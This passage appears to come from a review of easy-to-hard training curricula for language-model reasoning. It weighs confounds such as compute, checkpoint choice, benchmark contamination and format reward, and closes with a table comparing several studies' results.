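Runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of computation. Hard problems usually have longer answers, so a schedule that ends with them may use more. Mordig and colleagues hold the number of updates constant, but not the computation. Parashar and colleagues describe their curricula as 2.5 to 3 times as sample-efficient as hard-only training, because the Gaussian run used 3,580 hard problems and hard-only training used 12,800. But every run used 12,800 samples in total, and balanced sampling used only 3,200 hard ones.

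The published scores for several of the adaptive schedules described earlier come from the best checkpoint. Mordig and colleagues instead report scores from the final epoch, but most of the evidence for schedules does not include a full curve of training and out-of-domain scores.

Benchmark contamination is less of a problem for comparing schedules than for judging how much a model has learned, because the models being compared had the same earlier exposure to the benchmark. It can still shrink the measured difference between schedules, or exaggerate it if one schedule brings back memorised answers sooner. Mordig and colleagues chose synthetic problems to avoid contamination. Generated puzzles such as six-number Countdown are also less likely to be contaminated than MATH or AIME.

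Answer format is harder to rule out as an explanation, because both Parashar and colleagues and Mordig and colleagues give some reward for it, and a schedule that begins with easy problems could teach it sooner. Mordig and colleagues report format separately and find that, even before training, nearly all responses were validly formatted for every model except Llama 3.2 1B. The E2H results don't include this check. Part of E2H's lead on MATH with Llama also reflects a baseline run that learned almost nothing. Balanced GRPO left Llama's score on the easiest problems unchanged at 65.9% and lowered its Level 5 score.

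| Study | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parashar and colleagues | RL | Harder instances of the same tasks | Best Gaussian setting ahead in 9 of 9 cases, cosine in 5 of 9 |
| Mordig and colleagues | RL and supervised | Harder instances of the same tasks | No consistent advantage over random sampling |
| Zhu and colleagues | RL | Whole range of difficulty, including unseen levels | Uniform mixing best overall; curricula help on harder parts |
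| *Reasoning Gym* | RL | Same task, all word lengths | Adaptive curriculum ahead at every length |
| *Unlocking the Unsolvable* | RL | Held-out problems without hints | Curricula faster, final scores similar |
| Ding and Ye | Supervised | Held-out problems from the same tasks | Best fixed schedule differs by task |
| Parashar and colleagues | RL | Other mathematics benchmarks | Both schedules ahead of balanced sampling |
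| Chen, Jiao and colleagues | RL, constant selection | Other mathematics benchmarks | Gains on three tests, none on AIME or from a narrow pool |
| Jia and colleagues | Supervised | Other mathematics benchmarks | No order best throughout |
| *Learning at the Right Pace* | RL | Science after mathematics | Schedule ahead, but close to guessing |
| *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling* | RL, no schedule | Coding and science after mathematics | New algorithm ahead of PPO and GRPO |
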